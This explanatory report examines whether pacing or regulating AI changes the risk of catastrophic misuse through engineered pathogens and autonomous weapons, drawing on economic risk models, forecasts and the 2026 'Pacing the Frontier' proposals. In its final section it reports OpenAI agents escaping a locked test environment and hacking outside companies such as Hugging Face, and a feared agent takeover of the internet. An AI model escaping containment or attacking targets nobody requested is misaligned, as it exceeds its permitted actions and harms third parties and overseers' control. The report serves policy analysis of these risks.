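# Does the Pace or Regulation of AI Development Change the Risk of Catastrophic Misuse? Engineered Pathogens and Autonomous Weapons

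## What catastrophic misuse is, and what it means to pace or regulate AI

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of AI to cause deaths or damage on a very large scale. The user may be a government, an armed group or a single person. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, puts biological weapons first among its concerns because AI could help someone engineer a pathogen that spreads faster or kills more often than natural diseases do. The worry about autonomous weapons is that a few commanders could direct more firepower than their soldiers could operate by hand, because these weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention.

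Pacing AI means deliberately slowing the growth of its capabilities without stopping it. Regulation is a broader term. A government can regulate who may use an AI model, what a laboratory may handle, or which weapons an army may own without limiting the speed of AI research. Companies can also slow development voluntarily.

There is no agreed death toll at which misuse becomes catastrophic. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) counted harm as catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. They asked 272 experts how likely various AI risks were to cause harm on that scale between 2025 and 2030. For a category that combines weapons and cyberattacks, the average estimate was 21 percent if organisations and governments carried on as before, and 12 percent if they took pragmatic,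 cost-effective precautions. These figures are averages of expert opinion, and they would include a cyberattack that caused huge financial losses but killed nobody. Saeri and colleagues also note that forecasting tournaments produced far lower estimates, between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030, though one of those tournaments used a threshold of 800 million deaths.

### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

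The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the science for governments, separates malicious use from malfunctions. In a malfunction, nobody intends the harm. For example, an AI system might give a doctor a wrong diagnosis or write faulty code that a company then runs. The gravest malfunction in the report is loss of control, in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only with extreme effort or losses, or not at all. Catastrophic misuse can happen without any malfunction, when a user who wants to kill people asks an AI for help and it complies.

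Misuse overlaps with other kinds of AI risk. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone could instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or conviction. Saeri and colleagues put harm that requires a human to use AI as a weapon in one category, and harm that could come equally from misuse, accident or a system with the wrong goals in another. They concede that an AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

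Many arguments for slowing AI concern loss of control, and they apply differently to misuse. The danger of losing control arises with frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, and delaying them gives researchers longer to learn how to control them. Someone planning mass murder, however, may not need a frontier model. An older model that has become cheap and easy to copy might be enough, so the pace of frontier development affects the risk of misuse mainly through the models that become common a year or two later.

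In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner reports that people who want to restrict AI because of terrorists and hackers often turn out, when pressed, to be at least as worried about AI taking over. She suspects they cite misuse because it sounds more respectable. The two dangers may also call for different remedies. Toner has more faith in adaptation as a defense against misuse than against a takeover, because societies have long experience of adapting to people misusing new tools, but none of living with machines more capable than people.

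### Why pathogens and autonomous weapons differ

Because a pathogen copies itself, the number of people it kills depends far more on how it spreads than on how much is released, so a small group might be able to do what once took an army. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is most concerned about people who have the motive for an attack but lack the skill. In a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes, he describes most such attackers as disturbed and unpredictable individuals, who stand to gain most from AI that makes killing easier. He does not expect an attack immediately after many people become able to carry one out. But across millions of people and several years, he thinks there is a real danger of a large attack, which could kill or injure millions.

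The arithmetic behind that argument is simple. Suppose that N people are able to carry out such an attack, and that each has the same small chance p, in any year, of trying and succeeding. If their decisions are independent, the chance of at least one successful attack in T years is

1 − (1 − p)^(N × T)

If p were one in ten million, an invented value, the chance over ten years would be about 1 percent with 10,000 able people and about 63 percent with a million, even though no individual had become more dangerous. In reality, the people whom AI newly equips may be less skilled than the experts who could already do it, which would lower p, and a first attack would put every government on alert. But the formula shows why the number of capable people matters so much, and why years of exposure add up. Economists use "state risk" for risk that accrues with each year at a given level of technology,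 and "transition risk" for risk that comes from each step to a new level.

Autonomous weapons do not multiply, so each further attack needs another drone or another sortie, and the death toll grows roughly in proportion to the number used. Killing on a catastrophic scale would take factories, explosives, transport and a great many machines, which states have and lone attackers do not. An armed group with a few dozen drones could commit a massacre and still fall far short of a million deaths. The guidance software is the exception, because anyone who has it can copy it almost for free.

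Governments favor rules that keep dangerous biological advice from private individuals, because almost every government fears biological attacks by individuals. The most likely users of autonomous weapons, however, are armed forces, so governments would have to write rules that bind their own militaries.

### Four ways to intervene

The broadest intervention is to slow the growth of AI capabilities. A developer might wait six months before training a stronger model while outside testers examine its current one. Such a delay affects every use of AI, including vaccine research.

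A developer can instead restrict who gets a model. Bengio and colleagues report that Google DeepMind gives only selected researchers access to AlphaProteo, which designs new proteins. AlphaProteo is a biological design tool, meaning an AI model trained on biological data to predict or design molecules or genetic sequences. Many other such tools are open to all, and Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3 percent had any safeguard. A developer can also let everybody use a model but have it refuse dangerous requests unless the user has passed a check. Neither restriction works once a developer releases an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies and users can remove the refusals.

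Keeping a model closed gives only limited protection. Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability. The most advanced model of the day always needs enormous computing power, so a government can keep track of the few organisations able to build one. Helping a novice make a known pathogen takes a fixed level of ability, and the cost of reaching that level falls quickly after the first developer gets there. Toner concludes that anyone who tries to keep such an ability scarce permanently will need ever more intrusive surveillance, which will become less and less effective.

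Controls on physical materials and laboratories work differently because materials, unlike software, cannot be copied. In synthesis screening, for example, a company that sells made-to-order DNA or RNA checks the order and the customer before shipping. The check works regardless of which AI model the customer used, if any. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* argues that governments could partly enforce nuclear controls because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. Even so, enforcement took decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation.

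Finally, governments can prohibit a weapon or its use. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, states have promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Such a prohibition applies whether or not anyone used AI to make the weapon.

### From intent to harm

Each of these interventions acts at a different point on the way to an attack. An attacker must first want to cause harm, then learn how, obtain what they need, turn it into a working weapon and use it. The table outlines these steps.

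| Step | Engineered pathogen | Autonomous weapon | Interventions that act here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | A person, group or government decides to attack | A government or armed group decides to field the weapon | Prohibition, through penalties and stigma |
| Knowledge | Scientific understanding and practised laboratory skill | Guidance software and engineering | Slower capability growth; restricted access to models |
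| Materials | Biological material and equipment | Chips, airframes and explosives | Control of materials |
| Production | Laboratory work | Assembly, usually in quantity | Laboratory rules; prohibition, where someone can inspect |
| Use | Release, after which the agent spreads by itself | Launch, repeated for each attack | Prohibition of use |

For pathogens, AI most directly affects access to the knowledge needed to make a weapon. Bengio and colleagues describe systems that gather scattered information, explain it and help users work out why a laboratory procedure failed, which used to take hands-on experience. An attack still fails if any one step fails, and some experts argue that novices remain far from a weapon because they must still acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complex procedures. Experiments are needed to measure how much AI improves a person's chances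 compared with other tools, which researchers call uplift.

AI agents can now operate specialised biological tools and some laboratory equipment on a user's behalf, so progress in AI may begin to make pathogens easier to produce, as well as easing access to the relevant knowledge. Controls on materials would then matter more, because software would do least to lower that barrier. A state that wants autonomous weapons, by contrast, seldom lacks parts or factories, and its decision to field them matters more than any shortage.

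### The offence-defence balance

How much harm a capable attacker can do depends on the defences they face. The offence-defence balance is the relative advantage between attackers and defenders. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses it as the ratio of the attacker's cost of carrying out an attack to the defender's cost of protecting against it. The defender has the advantage at 3:1, and the attacker has it at 1:2.

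Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Casey Aveggio and three co-authors at RAND, an American research institute, which suggests that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (Turner, 2025) summarises the study's reasoning. A released pathogen multiplies exponentially, while a vaccine has to be discovered, tested, approved and manufactured. An attack is cheap compared with the stockpiles and response systems that governments must fund every year. The attacker chooses one agent, one place and one moment, while the defender must guard against more than 1,500 known human pathogens everywhere and at all times. An attacker who fails can try again, but a single failure of defence could be catastrophic. Defenders do have more money, better laboratories and open science, while attackers must work in secret, but Turner warns that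 this advantage could erode as biotechnology gets cheaper.

This argument is structural and doesn't rest on a measured ratio, and parts of it look less lopsided on inspection. A plotter who fails may go to prison. Cleaner indoor air works against many airborne pathogens at once, so defenders need not prepare for all 1,500 separately. Still, the difference in speed between an outbreak and a vaccine is hard to dispute.

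*You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* also argues that a technology has no single offense-defense balance, because the balance differs for each pair of opponents. The essay imagines a state that has stockpiled a transmissible agent but never used it on a neighbour, for fear that the disease would spread back across the border. The neighbour then builds impenetrable walls against invasion, which would also keep the disease from spreading back, so the state loses its reason for restraint. That fear would not deter a lone attacker who expects to die anyway.

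The balance between attack and defence can also shift with investment. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe built simple mathematical models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both models, growing investment by the two sides favours the attacker at first and the defender once investment is high enough. Neither model describes an epidemic, so the defender's eventual advantage may not hold for pathogens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has no separate section on autonomous weapons, and its judgement about biology does not apply to them.

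If restriction only delays the spread of a dangerous ability, its value depends largely on how people use the delay. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that controlling which AI systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that societies must also adapt to the systems they get. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a frontier model first shows an ability and when that ability becomes widespread. Governments could use this time to stockpile protective equipment, extend disease monitoring and fund antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, though Toner acknowledges that very fast progress might leave too little time. Bengio and colleagues add that there is still little evidence on how well such measures work against harms from AI.

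Any attempt to pace or regulate AI therefore raises two questions. The first is whether it changed how many people could do harm, which for autonomous weapons means how many governments and armed groups could field them, and in what numbers. The second is whether it gave defenders time that they used.

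## Economic models of whether faster progress raises or lowers total risk

If the risk of misuse builds up with every year of exposure, slowing technology down could raise the total risk by adding years. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, December 2025 version) models this possibility formally and concludes that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. An earlier version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) went further, calling the trade-off between progress and survival "typically illusory".

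These models concern existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. An attack that killed a million people would fall far short of that, but the reasoning about time and exposure also applies to smaller catastrophes if the risk accumulates in the same way.

### State risk and the speed of progress

The model starts from a hazard rate, δ, which is the chance of catastrophe per year. In its simplest form δ depends only on the level of technology, A. This is state risk. A world in which many people can engineer pathogens and nobody can yet contain them is dangerous for as long as it lasts. The probability of surviving indefinitely is

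S = e^(−X), where X = ∫ δ(A) dt

and X, the cumulative risk, adds up the hazard over all future years. Since technology passes through each level once, the same total can also run over levels of technology instead of years:

X = ∫ [δ(A) ÷ speed of progress at A] dA

A world that moves through a dangerous stage of technological development twice as fast spends half as long there and takes on half the risk. The yearly risk may rise sooner, so people living through the acceleration may well believe it has made them less safe, but the total risk over all time falls.

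Permanent stagnation is the worst path in this model, because a constant yearly hazard, however small, eventually makes catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs and biotechnological hazards again.

Faster progress lowers total risk only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero. If it never does, a catastrophe will eventually happen however fast or slow progress is. The simple model gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall, so the paper adds an economic reason.

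### Why richer societies may buy more safety

In the fuller model a society can give up some consumption to reduce risk, for example by banning a dangerous process or paying for pandemic detection. Let x be the share of possible consumption that it keeps. Then

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

where δ̄ is a constant. A positive α means that better technology raises the hazard if policy stays put. The authors also assume that β is larger than α, so that a society could lower the hazard by holding its consumption steady and putting all further growth into safety.

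As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them, and they have more to lose by dying. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a poor society therefore sacrifices no consumption for safety, and its risk rises with its technology. Past a certain income, it sacrifices increasing amounts and the risk falls. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the theory that pollution first rises and then falls as countries develop. Long-run survival is possible in the model only if the value of extra consumption falls steeply enough, which they think the evidence supports. Faster growth makes the safer period come sooner. It also gives people a reason to be careful now, because the future they would lose is worth more.

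The effect is small in their illustration. They set today's hazard at 0.1 percent a year, which gives a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. Moving technology ten years ahead at once raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the values to make the curve easy to see, so this isn't a forecast.

The result depends a good deal on governments responding sensibly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that poor policy could weaken or reverse it, and they cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that actual policy is far from the best available. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) attaches a similar condition to the curve: societies will invest in safety "unless some force, such as lack of coordination, prevents us".

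The argument that countries spend more on safety as they grow richer is weaker for autonomous weapons, because rival states would have to coordinate. In a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter pointed out that fear of being conquered can drive spending on dangerous technology no matter how rich a country is. A wealthy state that expects its rival to field drone swarms may well spend its extra wealth on swarms of its own. The argument is more plausible for pathogens, since protecting one's own population from disease threatens nobody.

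According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that the 2020 version made consumption the source of risk, when technology is more likely to be the source of the worst dangers. In the newer model, the hazard depends directly on technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers his objection.

### When speed itself adds risk

Transition risk comes from the steps themselves. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conference slides (2025) give a frontier virology laboratory as an example. The total depends on how the yearly hazard responds to speed. Suppose the hazard is proportional to speed raised to some power ζ. Then the risk of crossing a given stretch of technology is proportional to

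speed^(ζ − 1)

If ζ is 1, each experiment carries a fixed risk regardless of how many others are running, as the economist Chad Jones assumed in what he called a "Russian roulette" model. Doing the experiments sooner changes only when the danger comes, though never doing them would avoid it. If ζ is 2, doubling the pace quadruples the yearly hazard but halves the number of years, so the total hazard doubles. That might happen if safety inspectors could not keep up with the number of new projects.

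Most technologies probably carry both kinds of risk. If s is the strength of the state risk, c the strength of the transition risk and v the speed, then with ζ equal to 2 the risk per unit of progress is

s/v + c × v

which is lowest when v = √(s/c). Going slower than that adds more exposure than it saves, and going faster adds more transition risk than it saves. The 2025 version reaches the same conclusion in general terms. In a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) reproduces, the authors accept that growth can be too fast for safety, but hold that the safest rate stays above zero while any state risk remains.

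A positive rate of progress can still be slower than the present one. Judging whether AI is now moving too fast or too slowly requires knowing s and c, and nobody has measured either.

Good policy can reduce transition risk, depending on how safety measures work. Trammell and Aschenbrenner observe that monitoring wastewater for new diseases covers any number of experiments at once, so it costs no more when research speeds up. Protective equipment, however, has to be provided to each laboratory separately.

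Deliberate misuse is mostly a state risk, because an attacker can strike in any year when the means exist. Releasing an open-weight model is a single step, but it raises the risk in every later year.

### What happens if only some technologies speed up

The argument for acceleration assumes that everything affecting the hazard speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this and give a counterexample. In it, the danger from technology grows as (1 + t)^k, where t is time in years, while protective measures improve on their own schedule and divide that danger by (1 + t)². If k is below 1, the total risk is finite and survival is possible. If the dangerous technology alone speeds up enough to raise k above 1, the total risk becomes infinite and the chance of survival falls to zero.

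Faster AI is unlikely to speed up every defence equally. It may help a laboratory design a vaccine in days, but clinical trials still have to wait for volunteers' immune systems to respond, and people still have to install ventilation systems. Faster, please!'s *AI acceleration*, a newsletter essay on the 2024 version, concludes that "Slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all". The model doesn't support that conclusion because it concerns technology as a whole, and its authors add that they are not arguing against regulating the use of risky technologies. The essay also reports Jones's more cautious conclusion about AI, that even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction unless AI also helped people live longer.

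The vulnerable period is the time between the arrival of a dangerous capability and the arrival of an adequate defence. Suppose the capability arrives in year 2 and the defence in year 10, and each year between them carries a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic attack. The total risk over those eight years is 1 − 0.99^8, or about 7.7 percent.

| What changes | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Years exposed | Total risk |
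|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 2 | Year 10 | 8 | 7.7% |
| Both arrive in half the time | Year 1 | Year 5 | 4 | 3.9% |
| Only the danger arrives in half the time | Year 1 | Year 10 | 9 | 8.6% |
| Everything comes three years later | Year 5 | Year 13 | 8 | 7.7%, but later |
| Only the danger comes three years later | Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 | 4.9% |

The 1 percent figure is invented, and real defences would reduce the risk gradually rather than end it on a single date. Still, the table shows that the gap between the two arrivals matters more than the pace. A delay lowers total risk whenever it postpones the danger by more than it postpones the defence. If the danger arrived three years later and the defence one year later, the total risk would be 5.9 percent.

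Transition risk could also cancel the benefit of speed. If halving the time to both arrivals doubled the yearly risk to 2 percent, the total risk would be 7.8 percent, slightly higher than with no acceleration.

A delay that leaves total risk unchanged still has some value to people who care most about the near future. If everything happens three years later, the risk up to year 10 falls from 7.7 percent to 4.9 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede in their slides that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology.

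A pause in frontier AI would fall somewhere between the last two rows, depending on how much of the defence has to wait for better AI. Stockpiling masks doesn't require better AI, but developing a drug that works against many viruses might depend heavily on it.

### Clancy's estimate for biology

The models so far do not show how large the biological danger is compared with everything that progress brings. Matt Clancy, then a research fellow at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate this in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024) by comparing the world as it is with one where all science stops for a year.

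A year of science makes later generations richer and longer-lived. Clancy estimates that it raises incomes by about 0.25 percent in every later year. But a discovery takes about 20 years to become a usable technology, and that technology takes another 54 to reach the average person in the world. The same year of science also brings the "time of perils" a year closer. This is Clancy's term for the period when small groups or even individuals become able to engineer viruses deadlier than natural ones. An engineered pandemic would cross borders within weeks or months, so the harm can come decades before the benefit.

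Clancy calculates that the pause would be worthwhile only if at least an extra 0.1545 percent of the population were killed each year on average during the time of perils, or 0.1315 percent with a more realistic account of how science improves health. The higher figure is equivalent to an attack that kills 1 percent of humanity every six and a half years.

To judge whether the danger is that great, Clancy turned to the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of its 170 participants were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of predicting short-term events, and the rest were specialists in particular risks. They made forecasts, argued in online groups and revised their answers, often spending dozens of hours on the task. The first three rows below give the median forecasts of the superforecasters and the specialists, and Clancy derived the last two from their answers.

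| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people within five years, by 2030 | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1.5% | 8% |
| The same, by 2100 | 4% | 10.25% |
| Extra deaths per year in the time of perils, as a share of the population | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Yearly risk of human extinction in the time of perils | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |

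Even the death rate the experts estimate is only a quarter of the break-even level. Judged by deaths alone, faster science is therefore the better choice in Clancy's model, whichever group is right. This holds even if the time of perils starts next year instead of around 2038.

Extinction makes the answer less certain because it would also destroy humanity's future. A pause is worthwhile on the experts' estimates if that future is worth more than roughly 100 to 500 years of the present world's welfare, but on the superforecasters' estimates the threshold is about 20,000 to 90,000 years. Someone who expects civilisation to last a few more centuries would therefore want to slow science down on the experts' estimates but not on the superforecasters'.

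Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers, and so perhaps understood the opposing arguments better, gave lower estimates of extinction risk. The participants most worried about AI also gave much higher odds of a catastrophe from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes, which suggests they are pessimistic in general. There is also a small track record for expert forecasts. In a 2014 study, experts estimated how likely various groups were to carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Their estimates added up to between 1.2 and 5.4 attacks, and apparently one took place.

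This evidence is inconclusive because the tournament had only 14 biosecurity experts, and a decade with one small attack is weak evidence about the chance of a very large one. The forecasts also predate ChatGPT. If language models have since made dangerous skills accessible to more people, both groups may have been too optimistic about the next few years.

Clancy studied the kind of science that universities do, and chose biology partly because AI progress comes mainly from companies outside that system. Clancy also considers the possibility that it is already "too late" because the discoveries needed for an engineered pandemic have been published and AI will eventually make them usable. In that case, pausing science would not reduce the risk, and continuing it would bring benefits without added danger. But the start of the time of perils would then depend on the pace of AI. A result that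 favours faster science could therefore be consistent with a case for slower AI.

### Racing to safety

Clancy also argues, much as Trammell and Aschenbrenner do, that if faster science brings forward both the start and the end of the time of perils, people spend less time in it. Scientists tend to shift their research towards whatever is killing people. Spending by the US National Institutes of Health roughly follows the number of deaths from each disease, and its infectious disease institute received large increases during the AIDS epidemic and again when the government feared bioterrorism. After May 2020, about 5 percent of new academic papers concerned covid-19. An engineered pandemic that humanity survived would probably prompt a similar shift in research.

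The tournament forecasts partly fit this picture. Clancy adjusted them to exclude futures in which AI transforms the economy or some other disaster comes first. In the experts' adjusted forecasts, the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that kills over 1 percent of humanity falls from 0.41 percent between 2030 and 2050 to 0.13 percent later in the century. The superforecasters' figure falls only from 0.06 to 0.05 percent. Clancy does not know how much of the decline the forecasters attributed to better defences.

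The historical examples are all responses to a threat that had already become obvious, so they give much more reason for optimism about a second attack than about the first.

Weighing these considerations, Clancy estimates about a 6 percent chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk, though he admits that such precision is "a bit of a fiction". He advises pursuing faster science and lower biological risk as largely separate goals.

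### Changing the order instead of the pace

In the worked example, delaying only the danger did far more good than delaying everything. The general strategy of advancing technologies that reduce risk and holding back those that increase it is called differential technology development. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* traces the strategy to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and mostly recommends advancing protective technologies. It says these can make a dangerous technology safer, defend against it or replace it with something less harmful.

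Sandberg's preference follows from Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture" that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually acquire every important capability technology could provide. If that is even roughly true, a ban can only postpone a dangerous invention, but changing the order in which inventions arrive can still save lives. Sandberg points out that vaccines could have come before long sea voyages, and would then have prevented the epidemics that Europeans carried to the Americas.

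In a 1955 essay that Clancy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques are too closely entwined for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". He observed that attempts to keep military science secret succeeded for perhaps five years.

Clancy replies that five years could be very valuable if AI is about to transform society. In the worked example, delaying the danger by five years without delaying the defence cuts the risk from 7.7 to 3.0 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research.

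Von Neumann's doubt that useful technology can be separated from harmful technology is also stronger in some cases than in others. An air filter is no use to someone making a virus, but a general AI model that can explain virology to a vaccine researcher can also explain it to an attacker, so its useful and harmful capabilities are very hard to separate. Sandberg's survey of past restrictions suggests that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, and to fail when people can develop it cheaply and out of sight. Controls on nuclear materials have had more success than US export controls on encryption, which failed in the 1990s because code is easy to copy. AI software is closer to encryption than to nuclear materials in this respect.

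### Why AI may make biological risk worse first

AI that speeds up biology adds to what humanity knows, and some of that knowledge will help people design pathogens that nobody can make today. This would happen even if every AI model refused every dangerous request, because an attacker could learn from the published results. The danger therefore begins once AI is good enough to do research. A common argument for hurrying AI is that sufficiently advanced systems could protect humanity from engineered pandemics, but complete protection may have to wait until AI, or a government using it, can detect and stop anyone trying to misuse biology. That would require an alarming degree of control over people.

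Compressing a century of biology into a decade would shorten the vulnerable period only if the defences kept up. Legislatures, clinical trials and construction crews would probably not work ten times faster. Developing protective AI very quickly would reduce the exposure, but would also leave researchers less time to make sure they could control it.

The objection has limits, because defences can lower the yearly risk without being perfect, and several useful ones, such as better ventilation and stockpiled masks, already exist. A government that put these in place while AI advanced could offset at least part of the added danger. Without that effort, faster AI looks more like the row of the table in which only the danger speeds up.

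### Models of loss of control

Economists have begun to model current proposals for pacing AI, but they consider a catastrophe other than misuse. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. Each month that a model is in use carries a "state hazard", and each advance in capability carries a "step hazard". Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, which adds state hazard without changing the step hazard. The benefit comes from the safety research that the company does in the extra time.

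In Gan's main scenario, development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A policy of doing safety research first and then resuming development lowers that to 8 percent, if safety research is just productive enough for the policy to meet both its risk limit and its deadline.

These figures do not apply to misuse. Gan defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and takes the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The safety research in Gan's model makes AI systems less likely to act against their developers. It would not stop someone from downloading an older AI model and removing its refusals, or produce vaccines. An equivalent model of misuse would need to include how quickly a dangerous ability becomes cheap after the first company reaches it, how many people would use it to kill, and how fast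 defences improve in the meantime.

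## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI and the case against them

In 2026 many of the people who build frontier models asked governments to help slow development. They mainly feared losing control of AI, and misuse was a smaller part of their case. But a rule that delays frontier models also changes the tools available to attackers and defenders, so the arguments about pacing have to be assessed separately for misuse.

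### From an employees' letter to draft legislation

On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on technical and regulatory ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not call for an immediate slowdown, but wanted the means to slow AI down if that became necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported more than 1,200 signatories by the next day, and Willison (2026), a software developer, later put the number at 1,324. OpenAI endorsed the effort in a statement reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The company expected AI might one day speed up its own development so much that the world would have to pace it.

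The letter followed two alarming disclosures by AI companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in June that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download.

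In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei (2026) proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that the evaluators could independently check whether companies kept their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where such agreements are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance. Amodei committed Anthropic to the evaluator access at once, but did not propose halting training.

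*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines legislation to enforce much of this. Parekh (2026) describes its requirements in the newsletter *AI*. A company would have to assess the risks whenever it began to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, would test models for biological, cyber and other dangers, and the government could block a release or even a training run. Evaluators would work inside the companies, much as supervisors work inside banks. Companies could not go ahead with models that crossed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

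The most novel element is a waiting period, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build the next.

Parekh also lists voluntary steps that Anthropic took. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it to make future models more capable. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests, improve.

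### Who supports the proposals and where they stand

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed with the September essay within hours, and that Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis backed its direction. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published their own essay on the same day as Amodei's outline. Altman and Brockman want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, to be raised only as companies prove that their safeguards work. As Parekh points out, they do not propose that any government enforce those limits.

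The response in Washington was cooler. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large firms could afford the rules and start-ups could not. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says the November proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

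Some critics think the plan is too weak. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. He argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown.

Congress has not acted, and eleven weeks after the September essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement. California already has a law on frontier AI, and its attorney general and a state senator have introduced a bill that would set "speed limits", as CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports. Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill for the new Congress in January, when their party takes control of both houses, but it would need President Trump's signature.

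### How much of the case concerns misuse

Amodei gives two main reasons for slowing down. One is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because AI now helps build AI. The other is the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Neither reason involves a person who wants to do harm, though he lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism among AI's wider risks, alongside economic disruption.

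Misuse was more prominent in June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei argued the government should require tests for several dangers, including help with biological weapons. In November he wrote that whether someone can use an AI system to build such a weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. That is a reason to improve safeguards, but it is a reason to slow down only if safeguards cannot keep up with capabilities. Anthropic's decision to hold back releases suggests that the company thinks its own safeguards have fallen behind.

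Amodei's explanation of how extra time would help does not apply to misuse. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Today's models are far more informative, so he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But extra time to prepare defences against pathogens would have been just as useful in 2023, when governments could have stockpiled masks and improved ventilation.

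### What extra time would do for defenders

The argument that defences need calendar time is nonetheless stronger for biology than for most other risks, since vaccine trials and construction take time. In his introduction to an essay by the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, the blogger Noah Smith suggests that slower AI development might allow time to improve security around biological laboratories. But a slowdown would not ensure that anyone used the time that way. Amodei's five legislative principles all concern the conduct of AI companies, and none would oblige a government to buy protective equipment or pay for vaccine research.

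The proposals would also gain only a modest amount of time. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait, if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all office work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day version, if kept up throughout, would delay them by about 2 and 4 weeks, respectively. The six-week training delay would gain only 2 or 3 days because research would continue in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

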